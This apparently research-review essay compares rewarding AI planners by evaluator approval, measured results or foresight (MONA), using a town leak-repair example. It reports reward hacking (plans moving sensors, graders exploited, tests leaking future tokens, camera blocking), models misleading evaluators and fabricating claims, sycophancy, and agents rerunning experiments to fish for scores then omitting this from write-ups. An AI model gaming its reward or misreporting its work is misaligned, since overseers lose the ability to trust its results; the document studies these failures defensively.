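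Twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. They expected the trained model's plan to lead to better results in 73% of comparisons, but found it clearer to execute in only 44% and more feasible in 36%. A jury of three stronger AI models also scored plans in machine learning, medicine and other sciences. The relative gains were 12–22% according to the paper's abstract, but 10–15% according to its results section.

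The planner also began to exploit its grader. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps, scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, which wasn't used in the reward, began to lag behind. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have misled the grader. The grader also rated plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less economical. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. They could do this because they had a stronger grader, and they noted that a developer training the most capable model wouldn't have one.

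Nobody carried out these plans, but the expert study suggests that the planner had learned more than how to fool a small model, because its gains in approval carried over to 25 better-informed specialists. However, the experts' view of which plan would lead to better results is the same kind of forecast that favored the AI ideas in the Stanford study. The low feasibility score is another reason for caution, because the Stanford team had found that AI ideas were less realistic than human ones in scope for a three-month project.

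These checklists could predict a plan's results better than an unaided reading, because they come from papers on completed work and an item may reflect a problem the researchers ran into. Testing this would require carrying out high-scoring and low-scoring plans and comparing the results.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, argued that checklists like these are too easy to satisfy. A model judged that it could infer 31% of the items for Goel and colleagues' machine learning goals from the research question alone. A planner could earn those points by paraphrasing the question. In PaperGym, the question comes from a paper's goal and background, while the reference answer behind the checklist comes from its methods and experimental design, with numerical results removed. The model judged that it could infer only 3.7% of these items. Not all of that difference is an improvement, since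 plans still need to be checked against the stated requirements.

PaperGym also uses its checklists in two stages of training. In the first, the planner writes a plan without seeing the checklist. A copy of the same model that does see it predicts the probability of each next word, and training moves the planner's probabilities toward the copy's. The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning on the checklist score, with a frozen model as grader. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by about five points at each of three model sizes, including from 33.7 to 38.6 for the largest planner, which has 8 billion parameters.

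The win rates come from a separate comparison between three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. An AI judge picked the version trained on PaperGym's data as best in 58.1% of cases, a version trained on an older checklist collection in 28.2%, and the untrained model in 13.7%. The judge also preferred the PaperGym version on "execution quality" and "expected impact", but it was judging how feasible and promising the plans looked. Wang and colleagues don't report executing the plans or running a human expert comparison like the one Goel and colleagues ran. The result is therefore good evidence that PaperGym's data teaches a small planner to write plans an AI judge prefers, but weak evidence about what those plans would achieve.

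In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far approval by checklist can diverge from quality in answers to medical and scientific questions. They trained one model with a weak grader and another with a strong one, and had three frontier models check the grading. With the weak grader, the share of newly earned medical points that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

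A better grader didn't solve the problem, because the checklists left things out. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78%. About 90% of the checklist weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Training made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues didn't grade by checklist alone either, but they preferred the trained model. The word limit and early stopping may explain the difference, though the tasks and judges also differed. For the water network, a checklist could require a budget, a map and a monitoring section, and the plan that moves the leak sensors could include all three.

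### Does training on approval teach persuasion?

Training can make a planner drift toward the evaluator's existing errors, but it can also produce new ways to convince the evaluator. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is an early demonstration. Models trained on a reward that stood in for human judgment learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When a follow-up experiment rewarded only correctness, more answers were correct, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because the models hadn't learned to explain their answers convincingly. In a pipeline with an approval step, a planner trained only on results might therefore write sound plans that the evaluator rejects.

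Later studies found the same pattern with other measures. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Small gains in success came with sharp increases in deception or disinformation.

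In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and argue for conviction before an AI juror. The model was given a fixed list of evidence, so each claim could be checked. The main reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Against a juror who started at 10%, training raised the average increase from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of two models. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with larger increases, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invention.

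The prosecutor's false claims weren't always deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognizing them as false. So asking a planner whether its own plan is accurate may become less informative as training goes on. The best remedy they found combined guidance on acceptable techniques, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading ones. The penalty requires someone to detect the misleading claims. For a repair plan, that could mean checking each statement against pipe records, which is easier than forecasting leaks. The experiment is more extreme than most approval training, because it rewarded persuasion directly and used another model as the juror.

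Experts judging plans have milder biases, but repeated training can magnify them. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compared research proposals from similarly rated systems, the longer proposal won 53–59% of the time, depending on the criterion. Suppose an evaluator approves long plans 55% of the time and equally good short ones 45% of the time. After ten rounds of filtering, long plans would grow from half of the planner's output to 88%.

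There is also evidence that approval training is blamed too much for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three open models whose developers had released versions from every stage of training. Training on human preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Even the versions trained only to predict text abandoned correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time.

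A planner may therefore tend to please its evaluator before anyone rewards it for doing so. Fine-tuning on example answers, before preference training, increased sycophancy on two of the three tests. If developers choose such examples because people liked them, they are already selecting by approval, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their results don't contradict the courtroom experiment, because the preference training they studied mostly used collected pairs of preferred and rejected answers, whereas the prosecutor kept trying new arguments on the same juror and was rewarded for the ones that worked.

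## What changes when executed results become the planner's reward?

Training on results fixes the problem with the town's planner in the approval example. A persuasive plan that leaves the pipes leaking leads to a poor sensor reading, so the planner receives little reward for it. But the planner can now also increase its reward by proposing plans that change what the sensors record without fixing the leaks, which approval training did not reward.

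### Reward behind an approval gate

Suppose the town keeps its evaluator. A rejected plan earns 0, and an approved plan earns its measured result. If R(p) is the average measured result of carrying out plan p, then proposing p earns A(p)R(p) on average, and the planner's expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_p \pi_\theta(p)\,A(p)\,R(p),\qquad \nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(p)R(p)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(p)\big]$$

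This is the earlier update with A(p)R(p) in place of A(p). If the plans start with equal shares and each round of training works perfectly, after t rounds each plan's share is proportional to (A(p)R(p))^t.

| Plan | Gated reward A × R | Share after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound repair | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 36.1% | 36.9% | 33.8% |
| Persuasive but weak plan | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 23.2% | 9.8% | 3.7% |
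| Plan that moves the leak sensors | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 40.8% | 53.3% | 62.5% |

The persuasive plan, which made up 84% of proposals after five rounds of approval training, nearly disappears. For two rounds, the sound repair and the plan that moves the sensors both gain share from it. Then the plan that moves the sensors starts to displace the sound repair. Over the five rounds, the average measured result of the planner's proposals rises from 0.65 to 0.84, while their average true value falls from 0.37 to 0.31. The town can't see the true value. The only hint in its records is that the approval rate drops from 67% to 55% while results seem to improve.

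The evaluator can prevent this with a veto. The plan that moves the sensors earns less than the sound repair once its approval probability falls below 0.42/0.95, or about 0.44. Just below that point, the plan fades slowly, and at an approval probability of 0.4 it would still make up 35% of proposals after five rounds. If an engineer checks every plan for changes to the sensors and approval falls to 0.1, the sound repair reaches 90% of proposals and the average true value rises to 0.66. This is much better than using either approval or results alone, because each catches the plan that the other overrates.

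This works only if the evaluator and the sensors make different mistakes. An evaluator that learned from past sensor readings which plans to approve might rate the plan that moves the sensors highly. With an approval of 0.9, that plan would receive a reward of 0.855, about twice as much as the sound repair.

The veto's effect also depends on how the developers treat rejected plans. If they leave these plans out of the training data instead of scoring them 0, and compare each executed plan's result with the average b for all executed plans, the expected push on plan p is A(p)(R(p) − b). Rejection then carries no penalty. The plan that moves the sensors has the highest R, so its push is positive whenever its chance of approval is above zero. A strict evaluator can slow the plan's rise but can't reverse it. The planner also comes to favor this plan if the developers correct for the gate by dividing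 each result by the plan's chance of approval.

Rewarding executed results also leaves the planner with an incentive to persuade the evaluator. If the executor does the same thing with two descriptions of the same work, both have the same R, so the one approved more often earns more reward on average. Suppose the evaluator approves the work half the time when it is called a "monitoring upgrade", but only one time in ten when the description says plainly that the sensors will move. The euphemism then earns five times as much reward on average. The neutral rewriting in *TIGER* guards against part of this problem, as do its penalties for misrepresenting earlier work or stating hoped-for results as fact, but rewriting can't restore a detail that the planner left out.

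### Why freezing the other parts doesn't help

A measured result depends on what the executor does and on how the instruments record it. Let τ stand for one course of events after approval, such as which pipes the crews replace and where the sensors end up. Let E(τ|p) be the probability that the executor brings about τ when given plan p, and m(τ) the score the instruments then show. Writing out R(p) gives

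$$J(\theta)=\sum_p \pi_\theta(p)\;A(p)\sum_\tau E(\tau\mid p)\;m(\tau)$$

Only π contains the planner's weights, so for the update, the evaluator, the executor and the instruments are part of the planner's environment, just as the soil around the pipes is. The planner can increase its reward with a better repair, but also with a plan that passes the evaluator easily, suits this executor's habits, or makes the instruments read high, and the reward does not distinguish between these.

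Freezing the evaluator and executor means that nobody is training them to behave badly, but it doesn't remove the planner's incentive to exploit them, because the formula already treats them as fixed. Freezing them may even make them easier to exploit, since a weakness the planner finds in a frozen evaluator will still be there in the next round.

The planner also still can't act directly, since it only produces text. But training now rewards that text according to what happens in the world after other systems read it. The open agency model was meant to loosen this link between planning and consequences.

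There is good evidence that a planner could get more reward by learning which ideas its executor can implement. Si and colleagues had models propose ways to improve a program that trains a small language model in mathematics. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas, 84% of them ran successfully. When GPT-5 implemented ideas from Sonnet, only 42% did. A planner trained with GPT-5 as its executor would therefore learn to avoid many ideas that another executor could handle. Some of that avoidance is desirable, since a plan is of little use if no available executor can carry it out.

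Training the executor on the same reward goes further. Its update has the same form as the planner's, with ∇log E in place of ∇log π. Because

$$\log \pi(p)+\log E(\tau\mid p)=\log\big[\pi(p)\,E(\tau\mid p)\big]$$

the two updates together are exactly the policy gradient for a single system that writes a plan and then acts on it. The evaluator now stands between two halves of one policy. The planner might come to write "standard monitoring works", and the executor might learn that moving the sensors is the best-paid response to that phrase. An evaluator reading the plan would have no reason to object. With a frozen executor, the planner can exploit only the readings of a phrase that the executor already has.

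Developers can test for such private conventions by giving the plans to an executor that took no part in the training. If the results are much worse, the plans don't meet the open agency model's requirement that they be clear enough for someone else to carry out.

### Research ideas scored by experiment

The experiment by Si and colleagues is a clean case of results as reward because its executor was frozen and it had no approval step. Besides the mathematics problem, they used the problem of training a language model with 124 million parameters as quickly as possible. For each idea, a model wrote ten code changes in parallel and could revise each up to twice if it didn't fit the existing program. The executor ran the first change that fitted and returned the score.

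Evolutionary search did well on both problems. In mathematics, it scored 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. The winning idea was to remove two standard parts of GRPO and then tune the settings. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached it in the second round and never improved on it. On the other problem, search cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

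The reinforcement learning experiments trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on batches of 256 ideas for the mathematics problem and 128 for the second problem. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds in mathematics and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the second problem, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. On the second problem, two simple changes (swapping one normalization method for another, and averaging the model's weights over several checkpoints) accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The model also wrote less and less reasoning before proposing an idea.

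The reward explains much of this. An idea whose code failed earned 0, so its expected reward was its chance of running multiplied by its score when it ran. This unintentionally favored ideas that the executor could run reliably. On the second problem, the score was one divided by the model's final loss, a measure of prediction error. The unchanged program, with a loss of 3.255, would have earned 0.307, and the best idea that any model found by search, with a loss of 3.141, would have earned 0.318. If an idea that good failed more than about 3.5% of the time, it would have earned less on average than a trivial change that always ran. The average reward at the end of training was still below what the unchanged program would have earned, so the whole improvement could have come from fewer failures.

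That can't be the full explanation, because the mathematics scores had much more room to improve and the best idea didn't get better there either. Si and colleagues point to a lack of exploration, and tried three remedies on the mathematics problem. Putting earlier ideas and their results in the prompt didn't help noticeably. A bonus for longer output kept the thinking from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas preserved variety but didn't clearly improve results. None of these remedies changed the difference in reward between a failed run and a useless idea.

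The collapse is fairly benign for safety, since the planner learned what its executor could do reliably and stuck to it. A more worrying problem appeared during early development. Several times, models changed the small language model's attention mechanism in a way that leaked future tokens. The small model is supposed to predict each word from the words before it, but the leak gave it access to the word it had to predict, so its loss fell without any improvement in prediction.

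Si and colleagues responded by locking the evaluation settings and writing a test that makes the small model predict one token at a time, so it cannot see later text. For the mathematics problem, they put the scoring code in a separate file that the executor could not open or change. There is no sign that the models were deliberately exploiting the score, but even an accidental leak earns a very high reward, so reinforcement learning would make such leaks common.

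Locking the evaluation lowers m for a bad plan, whereas a veto lowers A. Because the reward is a product, lowering either can be enough to make a bad plan score poorly. But a lock blocks only the ways of gaming the evaluation that its designers know about, and it can't help when the honest score is a poor guide to what people want. Si and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the winning ideas would still work on larger models or other data.

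Training worked better in a later experiment. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, turned 1,000 published AI papers into tasks in which a program can try to beat the paper's own method. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to propose ideas, first by imitating 1,000 ideas from other models' attempts and then by reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas that already had measured scores. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented the model's ideas for ten papers outside the training set, with instructions to follow them exactly. On their scale, 0 matches the paper's method and 100 is the average size of the change that a reference group of frontier models achieved. The median idea scored 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after reinforcement learning.

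Two-thirds of that gain came from imitation, and ten papers are a small sample for judging the rest. Still, a planner trained on measured results did better on problems it hadn't trained on. Si and colleagues' experiment wasn't designed to test this, since it used a single prompt for each problem. Training on many tasks may have helped, and so may Lu and colleagues' limit on how far reinforcement learning could change the model. The earlier training didn't improve the best ideas, and a higher median doesn't show whether this training did.

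Scientist World also defends against gaming by hiding about half of each task's scoring from the system working on it. A large gap between the visible and hidden scores suggests a shortcut. The agents that built one image-recognition task put every other image in the hidden half. This catches a method tuned to particular images, but not a trick that works equally well on both halves. Similarly, a second set of sensors wouldn't help the town if the plan moved those too. The agent that designed the split noted that a harder one would give a stronger signal but need more data.

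### Three ways to reward a planner through an executor

Research ideas take hours to test, but for quicker tasks, such as coding problems or simulated errands, developers have built planner–executor systems that run every plan during training. These systems differ mainly in how they separate the planner's contribution from the executor's.

A strong executor can succeed in spite of a bad plan, and the bad plan then gets the credit. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, a different team from the one above, built a system called EAGLET to deal with this. It runs each task with and without the plan, using two executors built on the same model, one expert and one novice. The planner's reward, apart from a point for correct formatting, is

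$$\sum_{e\,\in\,\{\text{expert},\,\text{novice}\}}\mathbb{1}\big[r_e(p)>r_e(\varnothing)\big]\,(1+\alpha)^{\,n_e-m_e}$$

Here r is the share of the task completed, ∅ means no plan, and n and m are the numbers of steps taken without and with the plan. The bracket is 1 if the plan helped and 0 if it didn't, and α sets the bonus for finishing sooner. If the expert already completes a task without help, the planner can get reward only from the novice's improvement.

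Both executors stay frozen. On simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping, EAGLET's plans raised the average score of an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 39.5 to 59.4, GPT-4.1's from 75.5 to 82.2, and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1. Neither GPT model was an executor in training, so the planner had learned more than the quirks of its own two executors. This is close to the test for private conventions described above, though there was less reason to expect such conventions with frozen executors.

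TraceLift, the system that Han and colleagues built for mathematics and coding, adds a judgment of the plan itself. Its reward is

$$0.5\,V+0.5\,S\,u$$

where V is 1 for a correct answer, S is the reward model's score, and u is the change in the frozen executor's success rate compared with having no reasoning to read. To train the reward model, they took sound reasoning for 6,000 problems and planted errors in it, such as missing cases and arithmetic slips. Compared with training on correct answers alone, the full reward raised average scores by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points in coding and 0.8 to 4.5 in mathematics, across three model families.

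So a judgment of the plan can add something even when results are easy to check, but a low score doesn't rule a plan out. Reasoning with a score of 0 still earns half the maximum reward if the answer is right. Adding approval to results would protect the town far less than multiplying the two. Suppose the town used this formula, with approval in place of S, the sensor reading in place of V, and a reading of 0.2 if the crews had no plan. The sound repair would earn 0.50 and the plan that moves the sensors 0.66. The latter would lose only if its approval fell below about 0.07, compared with 0.44 under the gate.

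Ye, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, trained both parts. Their robot follows written directions through simulated buildings. The planner picks a nearby target, and the executor drives toward it. At each step the planner earns

$$\frac{\Delta-\text{res}}{L}$$

where Δ is the new distance covered along the correct route, res is how far the executor stopped from the target, and L is the length of the route. The planner gets a further reward at the end for success, efficiency and keeping to the route. The executor has a reward of its own, for approaching whatever target it was given without wasting steps. Since the two rewards differ, the pair isn't quite the single system in the derivation above. But the planner does see the executor's own estimates of how well it would do on nearby targets, which is about as direct a way of learning an executor's habits as one could build.

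| System | Planner's reward | Frozen while the planner learns | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLET | Improvement over no plan, for an expert and a novice executor | Both executors | GPT-5's average rose from 84.5 to 88.1 |
| TraceLift | Correct answer, plus reasoning score times improvement | Executor and reward model | Coding average rose from 52.3% to 54.9% over results alone (7-billion-parameter model) |
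| MATCH | Progress along the route, minus the distance by which the executor missed | Nothing in the final stage | 67.7% success, against 65.6% with a frozen executor |

None of the three systems has an evaluator that can refuse a plan. EAGLET comes closest, because it discards example plans that made either executor do worse, but it does this only to clean the data for a training stage before reinforcement learning. Once the planner is in use, every plan goes to the executor. These systems therefore show how well a planner can learn from results, but they provide little evidence about whether an evaluator would reliably block bad plans.

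MATCH is the most informative source on the details of the reward. When Ye and colleagues removed the reward term for progress but kept the penalty for missed targets, success fell by 5.5 points because the planner chose targets so easy that the robot ran out of time. This resembles the collapse onto simple research ideas. In one test, an earlier system with a fixed executor failed to get through a narrow passage, then reached its destination by a wider route that contradicted the directions. If the score had measured only arrival, this would have counted as a success.

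Joint training helped slightly. Success was 2.1 points lower with the executor frozen and only 0.7 points lower when the two parts were updated in turns, although taking turns required 200 hours instead of 120. In *Memory Intelligence Agent*, Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026) also take turns, training the executor to follow a frozen planner and then the planner with the executor frozen. Each part still adapts to the other. Their planner also keeps updating its weights while in use, so there is no final version to inspect. For a developer who wants plans that an outsider can check, keeping the executor fixed seems worth the loss of about two points of success, at least on this evidence.

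Even when performance is the only goal, rewarding a plan by its results doesn't always work best. In *WebAnchor*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained web-search agents in which one model both plans and acts. They compared rewarding the model's first step, its plan, by whether the final answer was right with rewarding it by a checklist score given before the search began. Both versions then trained on final answers. At the largest size, the checklist version did better on all four benchmarks, for example 46.0% against 43.3% on one that requires finding obscure facts online. At the two smaller sizes, it did better on three of the four. It's hard to tell from a final answer which part of a long search went wrong, whereas a checklist scores the plan directly. However, the checklist also drew on results, because Yu and colleagues had derived it from past successes and failures.

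### When the result is a report

All these systems get their scores from a program that the planner doesn't control, such as an answer checker or a simulator. Much real work has no such program. For example, a contractor may report that a repair went well, or a research agent may write up its own experiments. The measured result is then a claim by someone who may gain from making it, and m depends on what the report contains.

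Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested such reports by giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Fable's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but the researchers put it at 15% after adjusting for Sol's slower training and excluding changes outside the task.

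The agents' own write-ups were more flattering. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Their transcripts showed that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say the statements in the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and they don't claim to know whether the agents were cheating deliberately or were confused.

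If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. A planner rewarded for its best reported score would therefore gain from every extra run, even if its ideas were no better. In the town, a crew could take readings on ten different nights and report only the lowest leak count.

These agents planned the work, carried it out and reported on it, so the experiment didn't separate these roles as an open agency would. Separating them would help, but the planner could still influence the report, because a plan can specify what to measure, how often, and which figure to report. An evaluator would have to check those parts of a plan as carefully as the repairs. It would be safer to have someone else make those decisions, set the number of readings in advance, and take the readings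 with instruments that the plan can't affect.

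## Can a planner be trained on the evaluator's foresight alone?

A town that doesn't trust its sensors could keep their readings out of the planner's training. The evaluator would score each plan on what it predicts the plan will achieve, crews would carry out the plan, and nothing that happened afterwards would change the planner's weights. This is approval training with two extra rules. The evaluator must score a plan before seeing any results, and the plan earns no credit for later plans' scores. The idea goes back largely to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote about "approval-directed agents" in 2014.

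### Judging a step before anyone carries it out

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought, contrasts two ways of building AI systems. Developers of an outcome-based system train the whole system on its final results. Developers of a process-based system divide the work into steps that people can understand, and supervise each step directly. Similarly, astronomers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, rather than because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

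The post applies the same contrast to a system that advises a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from financial returns which decisions look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that looked good to a human supervisor beforehand, with AI tools helping the supervisor assess them thoroughly.

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons to prefer process-based systems to outcome-based ones. For long-range work such as public policy, results arrive too late to learn from, if they arrive at all. And a system trained on a measure of success will eventually game it. But they also saw strong pressure toward outcome-based training, because end-to-end training almost always does better on any single measure. It also changes the components until they no longer make sense on their own. They placed Drexler's earlier picture of AI services between the two kinds of system, since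 each service has a clear role but learns from outcomes. A planner that gets its reward from sensor readings falls between them for the same reason.

Even when each step is scored separately, results can still influence training if early steps get credit for later scores. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, favored a version of process-based supervision that doesn't give early steps this credit. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reconstructed that version in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) after a long exchange with Karnofsky.

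In this version, the AI thinks in a sealed environment, with no live internet access and no contact with people. It then proposes a step in the real world, such as sending a particular email. Usually a person or a simple script carries out the step. Now and then the developers pause first, and an auditor scores how sensible the step looks without carrying it out. The developers use that score to train only the thinking the AI did since its previous step, so no training signal passes back through events in the world.

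The AI's thinking can be long and unreadable, even five hours of brainstorming, provided the AI can't affect anything outside while it thinks. Byrnes saw this as the main difference from Ought's approach, which seemed to depend on limiting the hidden computation in each step.

Karnofsky's version has the modest purpose of not reinforcing an AI for gaining money or influence unnoticed. Suppose an AI gains a little of either during a task, does better because of it, and nobody notices. Training on results would reinforce that behavior, which could become bolder and better hidden over many rounds. Byrnes agreed that auditing steps before execution prevents this. The auditor would still reward proposals that look better than they are, and explanations written for the auditor could become manipulative. But the AI would be manipulating the auditor only to score well in the next audit, which Byrnes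 considered much less bad than manipulating people into helping an AI escape.

### How MONA scores an action

In *MONA*, published in January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tested it. Rohin Shah, the senior author, had defended myopic training against Ngo in 2020, and later confirmed to Byrnes that the method was the same idea.

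Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation s that maximizes the immediate reward plus all the rewards expected afterwards:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA replaces the sum over the future with a judgment made in the present:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The evaluator must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences. To train a language model this way, developers split each recorded attempt into single steps, give each step its own two scores, and apply the usual policy-gradient update.

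An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain this by distinguishing two sources of foresight. In ordinary training, the algorithm finds early actions that lead to high scores later, whether or not anybody understands why. In MONA, an action earns credit for its future effects only if the evaluator expects and likes them.

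With good enough approval, the planner would lose no performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r^A equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, the myopic agent behaves optimally. If r^A instead equals the future reward that a human expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because it picks the best action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. So MONA could in principle produce a planner better than the expert. But "better" in these proofs means collecting more of the underlying reward. If that reward is a count of reported leaks, a better planner is only one that achieves a better count.

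### Which parts of the future the agent has reason to control

The paper's main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Earlier work showed that such an incentive can exist exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward the agent is optimizing.

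In ordinary training, there is a path to every later reward:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. In MONA, later rewards don't count toward the score for action a_i, so every path that matters ends at r^I_i or r^A_i. The agent then has an incentive to control only the current situation and its two current scores.

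The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram already assumes that no arrow runs from later situations to the approval score. Waiting to see results before scoring would add such an arrow, and reward hacking did return when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes. Under the theorem, the agent also still has an incentive to control r^A itself, for example by convincing the evaluator that a bad action will turn out well.

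An agent could also carry out a scheme that its training gave it no incentive to plan. An action that looks good to the evaluator might happen to be the first half of a scheme, and the agent could then discover the second half without having planned either. A trained model could also have long-term goals that its training didn't reward. Nor does a longer horizon always lead to a higher total reward. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

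### What happened in the experiments

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, on simple programming problems. In each attempt, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem described in words. A frozen copy of the model checked whether each test had a valid input and the right expected output, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Then the model wrote a program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution.

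The researchers ran both kinds of training ten times with different random seeds, using the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary training let the program's score flow back to the step in which the model wrote the tests. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and the program returned its input unchanged. Each copy of the test was valid and correct, so it contained no error for the frozen model to mark down.

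The ordinary model scored higher than the MONA model during training but did badly on better, held-out tests that it hadn't written. The MONA model outperformed it on those tests, and its program for the sorting problem sorted the list.

MONA's scores didn't reward varied tests, though. Gemini probably already tended to write them, and MONA gave it no incentive to stop, whereas ordinary training did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that withholding later results can preserve good behavior that a bad incentive would otherwise train away. It is weaker evidence about whether an evaluator's foresight can teach a planner something it doesn't already tend to do.

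MONA also didn't prevent cheating within a single step. The model sometimes wrote programs that recognized each test input and returned a stored answer. These programs were long, so the length penalty outweighed the reward they gained by cheating. Without that penalty or someone reading the code, MONA training would have rewarded them.

In a second experiment, the model decided on loan applications. Ordinary training led it to rely on an attribute it wasn't supposed to use, while MONA did not.

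The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, most resembles the town's leak sensors. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, but its designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going into the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. The agent loses 0.01 points per move, and a game lasts at most 50 moves. To calculate approval, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best way to play as intended, then scored each situation by how well an agent playing that way would do from there.

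With this approval, an agent that looked only one move ahead did what the designers wanted. As they lengthened its horizon, it became more likely to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the published neural-network runs, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA. It also reports that when a learned model replaced the exact approval, the agent did the intended task in only 11.9% of games in the best of some small pilot runs.

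Farquhar and colleagues also tested how accurate the foresight had to be by adding random errors to the approval scores. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but there was usually some intermediate horizon at which it performed well without cheating. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon, but it was better at avoiding the cheat than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

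An evaluator's errors can still matter, because they aren't always random. The evaluators discussed earlier consistently preferred certain kinds of plan, such as long ones, whereas random errors don't favor any particular kind of action.

Another test started with a neural network that already cheated in every game, so luck in what it tried couldn't explain an improvement. Training with MONA stopped the cheating in about as many steps as training a new agent from scratch. This is better evidence than the programming experiment that an evaluator's foresight can correct a planner, although the approval came from a perfect calculation of the intended behavior, which no evaluator of repair plans will have.

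### Treating a whole plan as one step

The town's planner writes complete plans, so it is natural to treat each plan as one step. If the town asks for only one plan, there are no later scores to withhold, so a horizon of one step changes nothing. MONA matters when the same planner writes a series of plans for the same pipes.

Suppose the planner works for the town for two years, and the town carries out whatever the planner proposes. In the first year, the planner proposes one of the three plans, and its score is the evaluator's approval. In the second year, it plans routine maintenance, and its score is that year's sensor reading, which depends mostly on what happened in the first year.

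| First-year plan | Approval, year 1 | Sensor reading, year 2 | Total score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound repair | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Persuasive but weak plan | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Plan that moves the leak sensors | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.1 |

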